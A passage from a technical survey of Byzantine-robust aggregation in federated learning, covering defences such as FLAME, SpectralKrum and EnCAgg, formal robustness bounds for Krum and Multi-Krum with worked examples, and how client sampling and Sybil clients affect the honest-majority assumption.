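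3. It adds random noise to the new model, in proportion to the limit, to blur whatever remains of a backdoor.

Cosine distance ignores an update's length, so FLAME's second stage limits it. Noise alone could suppress a backdoor, but the amount required would also damage the model's ordinary accuracy. FLAME needs less noise because it first removes suspicious clients and limits the length of the remaining updates.

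If the seven numbers are the vectors to be clustered, the five positive ones point the same way and form the majority. The median length over all seven is 1.2, so the server again obtains 1.06 and then adds noise. Most of the computing time goes to comparing every pair of models, which takes time proportional to n²d, as in Krum.

HDBSCAN has an advantage over simpler clustering methods that always produce a fixed number of groups. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise defences that split the updates into two clusters with k-means and keep the larger one. Such a defence discards some updates even when no one attacks. Given only the five honest numbers, for instance, the best two-way split would separate 1.7 from the others. HDBSCAN can place all five in one cluster, although Zhang, Yang and colleagues warn that it may break honest updates into several groups when clients'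 data differ.

### New scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent defences still select and average a subset of similar updates. The main change is the form in which the server compares the updates.

One line of work splits each update by layer, because some layers have far more parameters than others. In the MNIST network of McMahan and colleagues, a single layer holds about 1.61 million of the 1.66 million parameters. When Krum compares whole updates, that layer largely determines the distances, and a suspicious change in a small layer may hardly affect them. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) applies Krum separately to each layer and joins the selected layers into one update. These layers may come from different clients, so the complete update can be one that no client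 sent.

Their method also replaces Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which they say works better when there are few updates and very many parameters. The server also limits updates to the median length, as FLAME does. García-Márquez and colleagues apply the same scheme to Bulyan and to the medoid, and report that it improved accuracy in every scenario they tested, by up to 16%. The server still has to choose f, and the computing time is about the same because the separate layers add up to the same d coordinates.

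SpectralKrum scores updates the way Krum does but compares them in far fewer dimensions. It relies on Tripathi and colleagues' observation that the combined updates of successive rounds tend to vary along a limited number of directions. The server stores recent aggregated updates, 50 in the recommended setting, and removes those with extreme lengths. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the remaining updates vary most, and keeps between 20 and 100 of these directions for a typical image model.

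The server splits each new update into a projection, which lies along the stored directions, and a residual, which is the remainder. For example, if the only stored direction were horizontal, the update (3, 4) would have a projection of 3 and a residual of length 4. The server scores the projections with Krum and selects the n − f − 2 best clients. It then rejects any of these whose residual is longer than a threshold, and averages the full updates of the rest. It adds the new average to the store and drops the oldest one. In the first rounds, before there is enough history, the server uses a median instead.

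Krum's comparisons now take much less computation, because each involves at most 100 numbers rather than a million or more. But the server has to project every update and maintain the PCA. There are also more settings to choose: f, the number of directions, the number of stored rounds, the amount of trimming and the threshold. The default threshold is the 98th percentile of the stored averages' residual lengths. This may be too strict for individual clients, because averaging smooths out differences between updates. If every selected client fails the test, the published algorithm keeps only the one with the shortest residual, so it uses a single client, as Krum does.

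EnCAgg, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, is the defence that differs most from simple majority selection. It requires a few clients, at least two, to be known in advance to be honest. The server uses PCA to reduce all the round's updates to two dimensions, then clusters them by density. The distances between known honest clients determine how close two points must be to count as neighbours, so this limit can change from round to round. The server then uses the known clients to identify the honest cluster.

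Honest clients with unusual data may still lie outside that cluster. EnCAgg therefore reconsiders isolated points, using a small generator, a model it trains to produce artificial points near the edge of the honest cluster. These can fill the gap between the cluster and honest points just outside it. The server clusters the real and artificial points together, then averages the full updates of the real clients in the honest cluster. It excludes isolated points that the artificial points do not connect to the cluster.

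As Zhang, Yang and colleagues say, EnCAgg needs neither trusted data nor the proportion of attackers. But it does need to know that certain clients are honest, which is also a form of trust, and a strong one in an open system with millions of phones. It would be easier to justify among hospitals that have worked together for years. Knowing some honest clients lets the server choose a cluster that is not the largest. EnCAgg still scores, selects and averages updates, but it partly drops the assumption that the largest group is honest.

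### Comparison of the defences

The table gives the main computational load of each defence for n clients and d parameters. In the last column, b is the number of sampled coordinates and r the number of stored directions.

| Defence | Score | Clients kept | Chosen or known in advance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest updates | 1 | f | n²(d + log n) |
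| Multi-Krum, one pass | Same as Krum | m, usually n − f − 2 or n − f | f and m | n²(d + log n) |
| Bulyan | Repeated Krum, then distance from the median for each parameter | n − 2f, then n − 4f values per parameter | f | n²d |
| FABA | Distance from the current average | n − f | f | About fnd |
| Clique search (Sniper) | Whether pairs of models are within a set distance | Largest clique | Distance limit | n²d, plus a search that can grow exponentially with n |
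| Divide-and-Conquer | Squared position along the direction of greatest spread | n minus a multiple of f, or fewer after several passes | f, the multiple, b and the number of passes | Finding the main direction in n vectors of b coordinates, for each pass |
| SignGuard | Length, and shares of positive, zero and negative values | Largest cluster, less those that fail the length test | Length limits and clustering settings | About nd |
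| FLAME | Cosine distance between models | One cluster of more than n/2 | Noise level | n²d |
| Layer-wise Krum | Cosine distance within each layer | 1 per layer | f | About the same as Krum |
| SpectralKrum | Krum on projected updates, then length of residual | At most n − f − 2 | f, r, history length, trimming and threshold | About ndr for projection and n²r for distances, plus PCA |
| EnCAgg | Density in two dimensions | Cluster identified with known honest clients | At least two honest clients | PCA, two rounds of clustering and training a generator |

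Some defences compare whole updates, while others compare single layers, a few main directions or counts of signs. The server may fix the number of clients to keep or let the size of a cluster determine it. Several defences also filter parameters, limit the length of updates or add noise. None examines a client's training data or tests whether an update improves the model. They all select updates by comparing them with one another, and all except EnCAgg, which uses known honest clients to guide the choice, rely on honest clients being the dominant group.

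## What selecting a majority can and cannot guarantee

### Two equal groups

No rule that uses only the updates can protect a server when half of them may be Byzantine. Suppose two clients send 1 and two send −1. If the first pair is honest, the server should obtain 1, and if the second pair is honest, it should obtain −1. The server receives the same four numbers either way, so a fixed rule returns the same result. Returning 1 is wrong by 2 in the second case, and returning 0 is wrong by 1 in both. If the pairs send 1,000 and −1,000, the unavoidable error grows from 1 to 1,000, even though the honest clients still send identical updates. A better scoring or clustering method doesn't help, because its input is the same in both cases.

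An honest majority removes only part of this ambiguity. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0, two send 1, and the server assumes f = 2. The eight clients that sent 0 may all be honest, and since they agree exactly, the server should return 0. But the honest clients may instead be the two that sent 1 and six of those that sent 0, with two attackers also sending 0. The honest average is then 0.25. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so a rule that correctly returns 0 in the first is wrong by 0.25 in the second. The formal definitions of robustness allow for such errors by letting the permitted error grow with the spread of the honest updates.

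### A safe direction on average

The first widely used definition, from Blanchard and colleagues in 2017, concerns the direction of the result. It treats honest updates as independent random draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient g. Write F for the server's result, E for an expected value and ⟨a, b⟩ for the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α below 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions whatever f Byzantine clients send:

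1. ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0. On average, the result has a component along g, so a small step reduces the model's error.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖^r stays below a combination of the corresponding quantities for honest updates. This stops attackers from making the result occasionally enormous.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum qualifies if the honest updates are not too noisy. Let s be their standard deviation, meaning the root of their average squared distance from g. The noise condition is η × s < ‖g‖, where

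η² = 2 × (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)).

For ten clients and f = 2, η is exactly 6, so the standard deviation must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. Other rules have conditions of the same form with different factors. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) derives such conditions for three kinds of median. For minimum-diameter averaging, Guerraoui and colleagues give a factor of √8 × f/(n − f), about 1.4 times the 2f/(n − f) in the 2019 paper on that rule.

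| Rule | Factor for n = 10, f = 2 | Factor for n = 100, f = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| Krum | 6.0 | 36.1 |
| Geometric median | 7.5 | 23.9 |
| Mean around median | 8.9 | 28.3 |

The proportion of attackers is the same in both columns, but Krum's condition is six times as strict with 100 clients. Clients can reduce the noise by computing each gradient from more examples, but the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so offsetting a factor of six requires batches 36 times as large. Minimum-diameter averaging has the least strict condition in the table.

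Like the 2019 condition, these conditions all fail once the true gradient becomes small enough. Blanchard and colleagues therefore read their convergence theorem as a guarantee that the model reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most η × s and the error surface is "almost flat". Guerraoui and colleagues made this precise by requiring the noise condition only where the gradient is longer than some threshold. They proved that the smallest squared gradient length over T rounds is then at most the larger of the threshold squared and a term that shrinks like log T/√T. In the ten-client example, the threshold for minimum-diameter averaging without privacy noise can be 0.71 s.

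The definition also assumes that all honest clients draw from the same distribution, which is false when their data is heterogeneous. It can't be checked from the rule alone, because it depends on the gradients that occur in training. In a note on their paper, Guerraoui and colleagues call the definition a restrictive model and point readers to later work.

Xie and colleagues objected that the definition assumes an attacker corrupts whole updates. They considered faults that can corrupt any value in transit, as long as fewer than half of the values for each parameter are wrong. If ten clients each have one corrupted value, each for a different parameter, every update contains an error. Krum then fails, as does any other rule that returns a single submitted update. Averaging a subset of whole updates also fails, because each update brings its corrupted value into the average. The coordinate-wise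 median and the mean around the median tolerate these faults. This fault model suits unreliable networks better than malicious clients, who control their whole update.

### Why every group of n − f counts

Later definitions drop the probability distribution and require the result to be close to the average of every group of n − f updates. They cover every group, even though only one need be the honest one, because Byzantine clients can follow the instructions perfectly on data of their own choosing. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević et al., 2026) uses this to prove that a guarantee must hold for all groups. Suppose the result is unacceptable for some group of n − f updates. If the group's members are all honest, the guarantee has already failed. If some are Byzantine, their roles can be swapped with those of honest clients outside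 the group without changing any of the n updates. The server then receives the same updates and returns the same result, but the group is now honest, so the guarantee fails.

Resilient averaging, which Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea to a group's diameter. Let x̄_S be the average of a group S. A rule F is an (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule if, for any n updates and every group S of n − f of them,

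‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ × diam(S).

For the seven numbers used earlier (0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.7 and two values of −5), the definition applies to all 21 groups of five. One group consists of both values of −5 with 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, and averages −1.42. Minimum-diameter averaging returns 1.16, which is 2.58 away. This is acceptable because the permitted error is proportional to the group's diameter, which is 6.1 here, so with λ = 0.8 an error of up to 4.88 is allowed.

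Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that no rule can have λ below f/(n − f). Minimum-diameter averaging achieves twice this limit, 2f/(n − f). With ten clients and f = 2, the lower limit is 0.25, minimum-diameter averaging achieves 0.5, and their bound for a variant of Krum is 2.15.

The diameter depends only on the two most distant members, so one unusual honest client can inflate it. If seven honest clients send 0 and one sends 8, the diameter is 8 but the standard deviation only 2.6. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, therefore replaced the diameter with the variance. Their definition, (f, κ)-robustness, requires that for any n updates and every group S of n − f of them,

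‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × Var(S),

where Var(S) is the average squared distance of the group's members from x̄_S.

A rule that satisfies this for κ = 5 also satisfies it for κ = 6 or 100. Comparing two rules by their published values can therefore mislead, since a high value may only reflect a wasteful proof. Bareilles and colleagues fixed this in 2026 by defining the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ that works. Equivalently, κ* is the largest value that the ratio

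‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² / Var(S)

can approach over all possible updates and all groups S of n − f. They leave out the case where the group agrees exactly and the server returns its common value, which would give zero divided by zero. If the server returns anything else in that situation, κ* is infinite and the rule is not robust.

Finding one set of updates with a given ratio shows that κ* is at least that ratio. An upper bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every possible set.

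### What the 2026 bounds establish

Every rule has κ* of at least f/(n − 2f). In the example of eight zeros and two ones from the start of this section, a robust rule must return 0. The group of two ones and six zeros has average 0.25 and variance 0.1875, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.0625/0.1875, or one third, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 10 and f = 2. As f approaches half of n, the bound grows without limit.

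Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum, which averages the m updates with the lowest Krum scores, has a finite κ*. Blanchard and colleagues had sketched a proof under the older definition for the slow version that picks updates one at a time, but they left the one-pass version open. The 2026 proof has three main steps:

1. The average squared distance between two members of a group is exactly twice the group's variance. An honest update's score, taken as an average over its n − f nearest points including itself, is no greater than its average squared distance to the honest group. The honest scores therefore average at most twice the honest variance. Multi-Krum keeps the lowest scores, so theirs average no more than that either.
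2. The n − f nearest points of any update share at least n − 2f members with the honest group. An update with a low score is close to those shared members and so cannot be far from the honest average.
3. At most f of the m selected updates are Byzantine. The proof bounds their pull on the average separately from that of the selected honest ones, then adds the two.

The inequality sign in the paper's main theorem is printed backwards, but the proofs establish an upper bound. The following table gives the results for Krum and for Multi-Krum with m = n − f. Krum's lower bound applies to even n.

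| Rule | Lower bound on κ* | Upper bound on κ* |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | f/(n − 2f) | None in general |
| Krum | (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) | (√2 + 1)² × (n − f)/(n − 2f) |
| Multi-Krum | 4f/(n − 2f), if n > 3f | (n − f)/(n − 2f) × (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))² |

In numbers:

| Rule | Range of κ* for n = 10, f = 2 | Range of κ* for n = 100, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | At least 0.33 | At least 0.01 |
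| Krum | 1.00 to 7.77 | 0.98 to 5.89 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.33 to 4.43 | 0.04 to 1.33 |

The new upper bound for Krum is only a slight improvement, since (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83 and Allouah and colleagues already had a bound of 6. The lower bound is more informative. Krum's κ* stays near 1 even with one attacker among 100 clients, because Krum returns a single update. If four of ten clients send 1 and six send 0, Krum returns 0. The honest group may consist of four clients that sent 1 and four that sent 0, with average 0.5 and variance 0.25. Krum's squared error is then also 0.25, so the ratio of error to variance is exactly 1.

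Multi-Krum has a smaller upper bound than Krum, which agrees with practitioners' preference for it, but the bounds don't prove that it is more robust. The two ranges overlap in both columns, and for ten clients Krum could even be the better rule. Multi-Krum's upper bound is also too high when attackers are rare. With no attackers and m = n, the rule is ordinary averaging and makes no error, but the formula gives 1. The bounds do show that averaging more updates improves the guarantee. When there are very few attackers, Multi-Krum's upper bound equals Krum's until m reaches about 17% of n, and then falls steadily.

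### Ten updates that defeat Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum's lower bound comes from a simple set of updates. For n = 10 and f = 2, two clients send −1, six send 0 and two send a number just under 1, such as 0.99. Multi-Krum scores each number by its average squared distance to its eight nearest points, including itself:

| Number | Eight nearest points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (six clients) | Six zeros and both 0.99s | 0.245 |
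| 0.99 (two clients) | Both 0.99s and six zeros | 0.735 |
| −1 (two clients) | Both −1s and six zeros | 0.75 |

The server keeps the eight updates with the lowest scores, the zeros and the 0.99s, and averages them to get 0.2475. But if the clients who sent −1 are honest and those who sent 0.99 are the attackers, the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is then 0.2475 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so the ratio of error to variance is 1.32. As the attackers' value approaches 1, the server's average approaches 0.25 and the ratio approaches 1.33, four times the universal minimum of 0.33.

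Multi-Krum selects the attackers because they are very slightly closer to the centre than the honest pair on the other side. The median and the trimmed mean both return 0 here, and the plain average is −0.002. Returning 0 gives an error of about 0.25 whichever pair is honest. Multi-Krum chooses one side, so its error is zero if it selects the honest pair and about 0.5 if it selects the attackers.

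Minimum-diameter averaging fails in the same way. It selects the eight numbers from 0 to 0.99, which have diameter 0.99, over the eight from −1 to 0, which have diameter 1. As the 0.99 is moved closer to 1, the error approaches 0.5 while the honest diameter stays at 1. The rule's guarantee of λ = 2f/(n − f) is also 0.5 here, so it cannot be improved.

The result in this example depends on how many updates the server averages. Counting n − f − 2 neighbours, as the original Krum does, changes the scores but not the selection. Averaging only n − f − 2 updates discards two more, which here are the harmful ones, so the server keeps just the six zeros and returns 0.

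### The error that more rounds cannot remove

When clients are heterogeneous, later rounds may not correct a wrong result. Let the ten numbers above be the clients' target values for a model with one parameter w, so that a client with target a sends the update a − w. Two honest clients have target −1, six have target 0, and the attackers claim a target of 0.99. Multi-Krum's selection depends only on differences between updates, so subtracting w from all ten doesn't change it. The result is therefore 0.2475 − w in every round. If the server adds this to the model, w becomes 0.2475 after the first round and stays there, although the best value for the honest clients is −0.25. With smaller steps, w would take longer to reach the same value.

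Allouah and colleagues proved a general limit on this damage. Let G² be an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients at any setting of the model, with each client using all its data. For an (f, κ)-robust rule, after T rounds the server can output a model whose honest gradient satisfies

‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T,

where C depends on the starting model and on how sharply the gradient can change. Doubling the number of rounds halves the second term and leaves the first alone. Training therefore reaches a neighbourhood of a good model, and the size of that neighbourhood grows with both κ and heterogeneity. Since κ* is the smallest valid κ, it gives the tightest version of this guarantee.

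Part of this floor is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues cite a lower bound of order (f/n)G² for any learning algorithm. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) restates, with explicit constants, an earlier theorem that for some problems the squared gradient cannot fall below (G²/4) × f/(n − 2f). With ten clients and f = 2, the gradient in such problems is at least 0.29 G. With Multi-Krum's upper bound of 4.43, the guarantee of Allouah and colleagues allows a gradient as large as 4.2 G. In the one-parameter example, the gradient is 1.15 G.

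The theory establishes how the error floor depends on heterogeneity, but leaves its height uncertain by a factor of more than ten. Rules whose κ shrinks in proportion to f/n match the unavoidable error up to a constant. The trimmed mean does this on its own, and Krum can do it if each update is first mixed with its neighbours.

Gaucher and colleagues separate the two parts of the error most clearly for a convex problem, where the error surface has a single lowest point. The first part shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every round. The second stays at no more than

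κG² / (μ(1 − κB²)),

where μ is the surface's smallest curvature. The new quantity B allows for honest clients who disagree more when the gradient is larger: their variance may be as high as G² + B²‖gradient‖².

B can lower the tolerable share of attackers well below one half. No algorithm can give a useful guarantee for all such problems if f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half when B is zero and one third when B² is 1. If the steepest curvature is ten times the shallowest, B² can be as large as 18, and the limit falls to one attacker in 20, so an honest majority is far from enough. The guarantee for a particular rule also requires κB² to be less than 1. With κ = 4.43, B² would have to be below 0.23.

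Unlike heterogeneity, random noise need not leave an error that training can't remove. If all honest clients draw from the same distribution, the differences between their gradients average out over time. Farhadkhani and colleagues use this by adding momentum, which means each honest client sends a running average of its gradients, for instance 99% of its previous average plus 1% of the new gradient. They proved that with a suitable setting, any resilient averaging rule reaches an arbitrarily small error for every f below n/2. The bound on the squared gradient shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

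In tests on MNIST with five attackers among 15 clients, and on CIFAR-10 with five among 25, some attacks badly damaged training when clients did not use momentum. With a momentum coefficient of 0.99, resilient rules came close to the accuracy reached without an attack. Momentum does not remove lasting differences between clients' data, because a hospital with unusual patients still has them in the next round. The error bound in the corresponding theorem by Allouah and colleagues therefore keeps a term of 36κG², however long training continues.

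These limits all describe the worst case, and real attacks may do less harm. Guerraoui and colleagues obtained reasonable accuracy even in experiments that violated their relaxed noise condition. They suggest that the attacks in use are weaker than those the theory allows, so good test results do not disprove the limits.

### Where the result may lie

Researchers in distributed computing usually specify instead a region, determined by the honest updates, in which the result must lie. They call this requirement a validity condition. The classical condition, convex validity, requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, meaning that it must be a weighted average of them with no negative weights. The change to each parameter then always falls between the smallest and largest changes proposed by honest clients.

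Cambus and colleagues argue that this condition is unsuitable for federated learning. It requires more than (d + 1)f clients, where d is the number of model parameters and f is the number of attackers. For the MNIST network with 1.66 million parameters, protecting against one attacker would require more than 1.66 million clients in the same round. Practical rules such as the geometric median violate the condition but can still give useful results.

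They propose using the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. Requiring the result to lie inside it is still too strict in general. They prove this impossible for n ≤ (d + 1)f − d, although the proof assumes at least d − 1 attackers and so does not cover a network with more parameters than clients. They therefore enlarge the ball's radius by a factor c. A simple honest majority is then enough, and their best rule needs c below √2. That rule examines every group of n − f updates, so it has the same computational problem as minimum-diameter averaging. For existing rules they prove these values:

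| Rule | Sufficient c | For n = 10, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1 + 2f/(n − f) | 1.50 |
| Geometric median | 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 2.67 |
| Medoid | (3n − 2f)/(n − 2f) | 4.33 |

The enlarged ball is a realistic target, but it only weakly guarantees closeness to the honest average. A result inside it can be up to c + 1 radii from that average, or 2.5 radii for minimum-diameter averaging with ten clients. The resilient-averaging bound is tighter, limiting the same rule's error to half the honest diameter, which is at most one radius.

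The ball also lacks the main advantage of convex validity. Suppose half of the honest clients send the update (0, 0) and half send (0, 1). Their convex hull is the line segment between these points, so the update to the first parameter must be 0. The ball has its centre at (0, 0.5) and radius 0.5, so it also contains (0.5, 0.5). The server could therefore change the first parameter even though every honest client sent 0 for it.

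An intermediate condition, box validity, prevents this by keeping each parameter within the range of its honest values. But a result that satisfies it may be up to √d radii from the ball's centre, or almost 1,300 radii for the MNIST network. There is therefore reason to prefer the ball when total distance matters more and the box when individual parameters do.

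## Whether the counted clients are mostly honest

The guarantees for majority-subset selection apply to the n updates the server receives in one round. Security claims usually concern the whole client population, as when an operator assumes that at most 20% of its clients are malicious. If the server samples clients, a round can have a Byzantine majority by chance even when most of the population is honest. An attacker who can register extra clients can also increase the malicious share of the population.

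### The chance of a bad round

Suppose the population has N clients, M of them Byzantine, and the server picks n at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, all equally likely. A sample with exactly k Byzantine clients combines one of C(M, k) choices of Byzantine clients with one of C(N − M, n − k) choices of honest ones, so its probability is

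P(k) = C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n).

This is the hypergeometric distribution. For 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and a sample of ten, it gives:

| Byzantine clients in the sample | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 26.8% |
| 2 | 31.8% |
| 3 | 20.9% |
| 4 | 8.4% |
| 5 or more | 2.5% |

In about 2.5% of rounds, at least half of the sampled clients are Byzantine, and no rule that uses only the updates can then protect the server. If rounds are independent, the probability of at least one such round in 100 is about 92%.

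Some defences reach their limits sooner. Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so it allows at most three Byzantine clients among ten. The sample contains more than three in 11% of rounds. A server that sets f = 2, because 20% of ten is two, underestimates the number of attackers in 32% of rounds.

Larger samples reduce the risk quickly. With 20 clients per round, the chance that at least half the sampled clients are Byzantine at least once in 100 rounds falls to 6.3%, and with 30 it is about 0.04%. A phone application that samples 50 clients per round from millions, 20% of them Byzantine, has about a 2% chance of at least one such round in 10,000 rounds. But if 40% are Byzantine, about one round in ten has a sample that is at least half Byzantine.

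### Rounds with few clients

In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) study networks in which clients connect only now and then, for example through satellites. They simulated 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, and called a round exposed if at least 33% of its participants were malicious. When each client had a 2% chance of taking part in a round, an average of four clients per round, more than 21% of rounds were exposed. The 33% threshold is below one half, and a single attacker reaches it in any round with two or three participants.

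Attackers may also stay away when many honest clients are present and join together when few are. Even without such timing, taking part more often helps them. If the 20 Byzantine clients in the earlier example join 40% of rounds and the 80 honest ones join 10%, an average round has eight of each. Rounds without an honest majority may also come in clusters, because satellite passes and weather affect many clients at once.

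The model does not necessarily fail when the counted clients are not mostly honest. Maric and Abbas point out that the outcome also depends on the aggregation rule, the attack, the honest updates and the state of the model. In one simulation, attackers reversed the sign of their updates and the server used the coordinate-wise median. With an average of 60 clients per round, the squared error of the model's parameters fell below 0.001. With an average of six, it stayed around 0.01, so training was less accurate but did not collapse.

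In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) set f from the share of malicious clients in the population, as a real operator might have to. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, and Bulyan received 11 updates per round. With 20% of clients malicious, Bulyan reached about 52% accuracy under two strong attacks, but with 30% malicious, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level. The paper attributes this to Bulyan's condition, n ≥ 4f + 3, which 11 updates satisfy for f = 2 but not for f = 3.

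That explanation is incomplete. When four of the 20 clients are malicious, a random sample of 11 contains at least three of them 37% of the time, so the true number of attackers almost certainly exceeded Bulyan's limit in some rounds of the successful runs too. With f = 3, Bulyan's second filter would also have to average n − 4f = −1 values per parameter, which is impossible, and the collapse may partly reflect how the code handled that setting.

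With only two clients per round, Krum's condition cannot hold for any f. In one such run, Krum selected a corrupted update in round 7, and all 545,098 model parameters became infinite or undefined. Checking the condition before the run is an easy safeguard to add, and a version of the code with this check did not start the run.

Maric and Abbas tested a similar safeguard, skipping every round with fewer than eight clients. It removed the spikes in error but slowed training, because about three quarters of rounds have fewer than eight clients when the average is six. Saving updates until eight had arrived restored much of the speed. Even so, a random group of eight from their population contains at least three attackers about 10% of the time, which exceeds their own threshold.

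### How large a sample is enough

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) calculate how many clients the server should sample. In their simplest example, the server samples one client per round, so any Byzantine client it picks has full control of that round. If 20% of clients are Byzantine, the chance of never picking one in 100 rounds is about two in ten billion.

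For larger samples, let β be the Byzantine share of the population, T the number of rounds, and ε the acceptable chance of ever sampling a group without an honest majority. A sufficient sample size is

n = ln(4T/ε) / D + 2, where D = ½ ln(1/(2β)) + ½ ln(1/(2(1 − β))),

with the first term rounded up. D shrinks to zero as β approaches one half. For 500 rounds and ε = 1%, the formula gives 26 clients if 10% of the population is Byzantine, 57 if 20% is, and about 600 if 40% is. Longer training matters much less, since at β = 20% doubling the number of rounds adds only about three clients. Allouah and colleagues also prove that, in a large population, a sample smaller than this by more than a constant factor is not enough.

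The formula overestimates how many clients the server needs to sample when the population is small. For 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and 100 rounds, it gives 50, but calculating the probabilities exactly gives 23. In an experiment on handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, and 500 rounds, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients.

Sampling more clients per round requires more communication, and the benefit levels off. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them Byzantine, sampling about 200 per round brings the lasting error within a constant factor of the best possible.

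The server must also assume a high f to allow for unlucky samples. In another experiment, 15 of 150 clients were Byzantine and the server sampled 26 per round. Such a sample contains fewer than three Byzantine clients on average, but Allouah and colleagues had to set f = 11 for their guarantee to hold in all 500 rounds.

### Guessing f too low or too high

Assuming 11 attackers when there are usually three has a cost. Let t be the true number of Byzantine clients in a round. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that if a rule is robust against f of them, and f is at least t, its robustness coefficient against t is at least

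f / (n − t − f).

With n = 26 and t = 3, this minimum is 0.15 for f = 3 and 0.92 for f = 11. The cautious guess of f = 11 thus raises the lower limit on the worst-case squared error about sixfold. If f is less than t, the error of some rules is unbounded. For example, a trimmed mean that removes three values from each end keeps one of four enormous values, and training can diverge. The coordinate-wise median avoids this problem because it doesn't use f.

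The paper tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using random noise as the attack. The table shows the final accuracy for several values of f, where 10% is chance level:

| Assumed f | Very different data, no attackers | Very different data, 4 attackers | Similar data, no attackers | Similar data, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 10.0% | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 11.5% | 78.3% | 25.7% |
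| 4 | 48.5% | 54.6% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by 11 points when clients' data were very different and by only two when they were similar. With heterogeneous clients and no attackers, assuming seven lowered accuracy by 22 points. The trimmed mean does not select whole updates, but the lower limit on the robustness coefficient also applies to rules that do.

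### Memory across rounds

The server can avoid depending on one small sample by remembering what absent clients sent earlier. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, propose a method called DeMoA, in which the server stores a running average of gradients, m_i, for every client. Let p be the probability that a client takes part in a round and α a setting between 0 and 1. In each round:

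1. A sampled client computes a new gradient g_i, changes its running average to (1 − αp)m_i + αg_i, and sends the result.
2. The server multiplies the stored average of every absent client by 1 − αp, so old information gradually fades.
3. The server applies a robust rule to the averages of all clients, present and absent.

Byzantine clients then account for the same share of the vectors in every round as of the population. Even if they send most of the new updates, their vectors remain a minority of those the server compares.

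Otsuka and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, and 10% participation, so an average round had two or three clients. With centred clipping as the robust rule, ordinary methods collapsed during the first pass over the data, while DeMoA kept training. DeMoA also performed best in most other settings, but poorly with some aggregation rules. However, with the paper's example constants and this level of participation, the proof applies only when fewer than one client in 540 is Byzantine, compared with one in five in the experiment.

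Storing past models also slows the start of training. Saranraj and colleagues combined a similar store with their own aggregation rule. When the server sampled two of 20 clients per round and nobody attacked, accuracy after ten rounds was 22.6%, compared with 53.0% for FedAvg. At that point about a third of clients have never taken part, and many of the stored models are old. More rounds improved the result in all 64 CIFAR-10 settings they tested.

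The delay could be much longer for phones. If the server samples 1,000 of a million phones per round, each phone takes part once in 1,000 rounds on average, and training may end before many return. Storing one vector for each phone would take 6.6 terabytes even for the small MNIST network, at four bytes per parameter. Storing a vector for each client is more practical with a few dozen or a few hundred clients that return often.

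### Sybils and fake clients

Larger samples and memory of earlier rounds both make the counted clients more representative of the population, which helps only if most of the population is honest. In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many client identities, called Sybils. If an open system has 1,000 honest clients, adding 1,000 Sybils reduces the honest share to one half.

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, argue that creating fake clients costs far less than taking over genuine ones. To control real phones, an attacker has to get past their security software or pay for access to phones that are already infected. The attacker can instead run many emulated Android phones on one computer and fully control each. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) also treats fake clients as the option that requires the least knowledge and ability.

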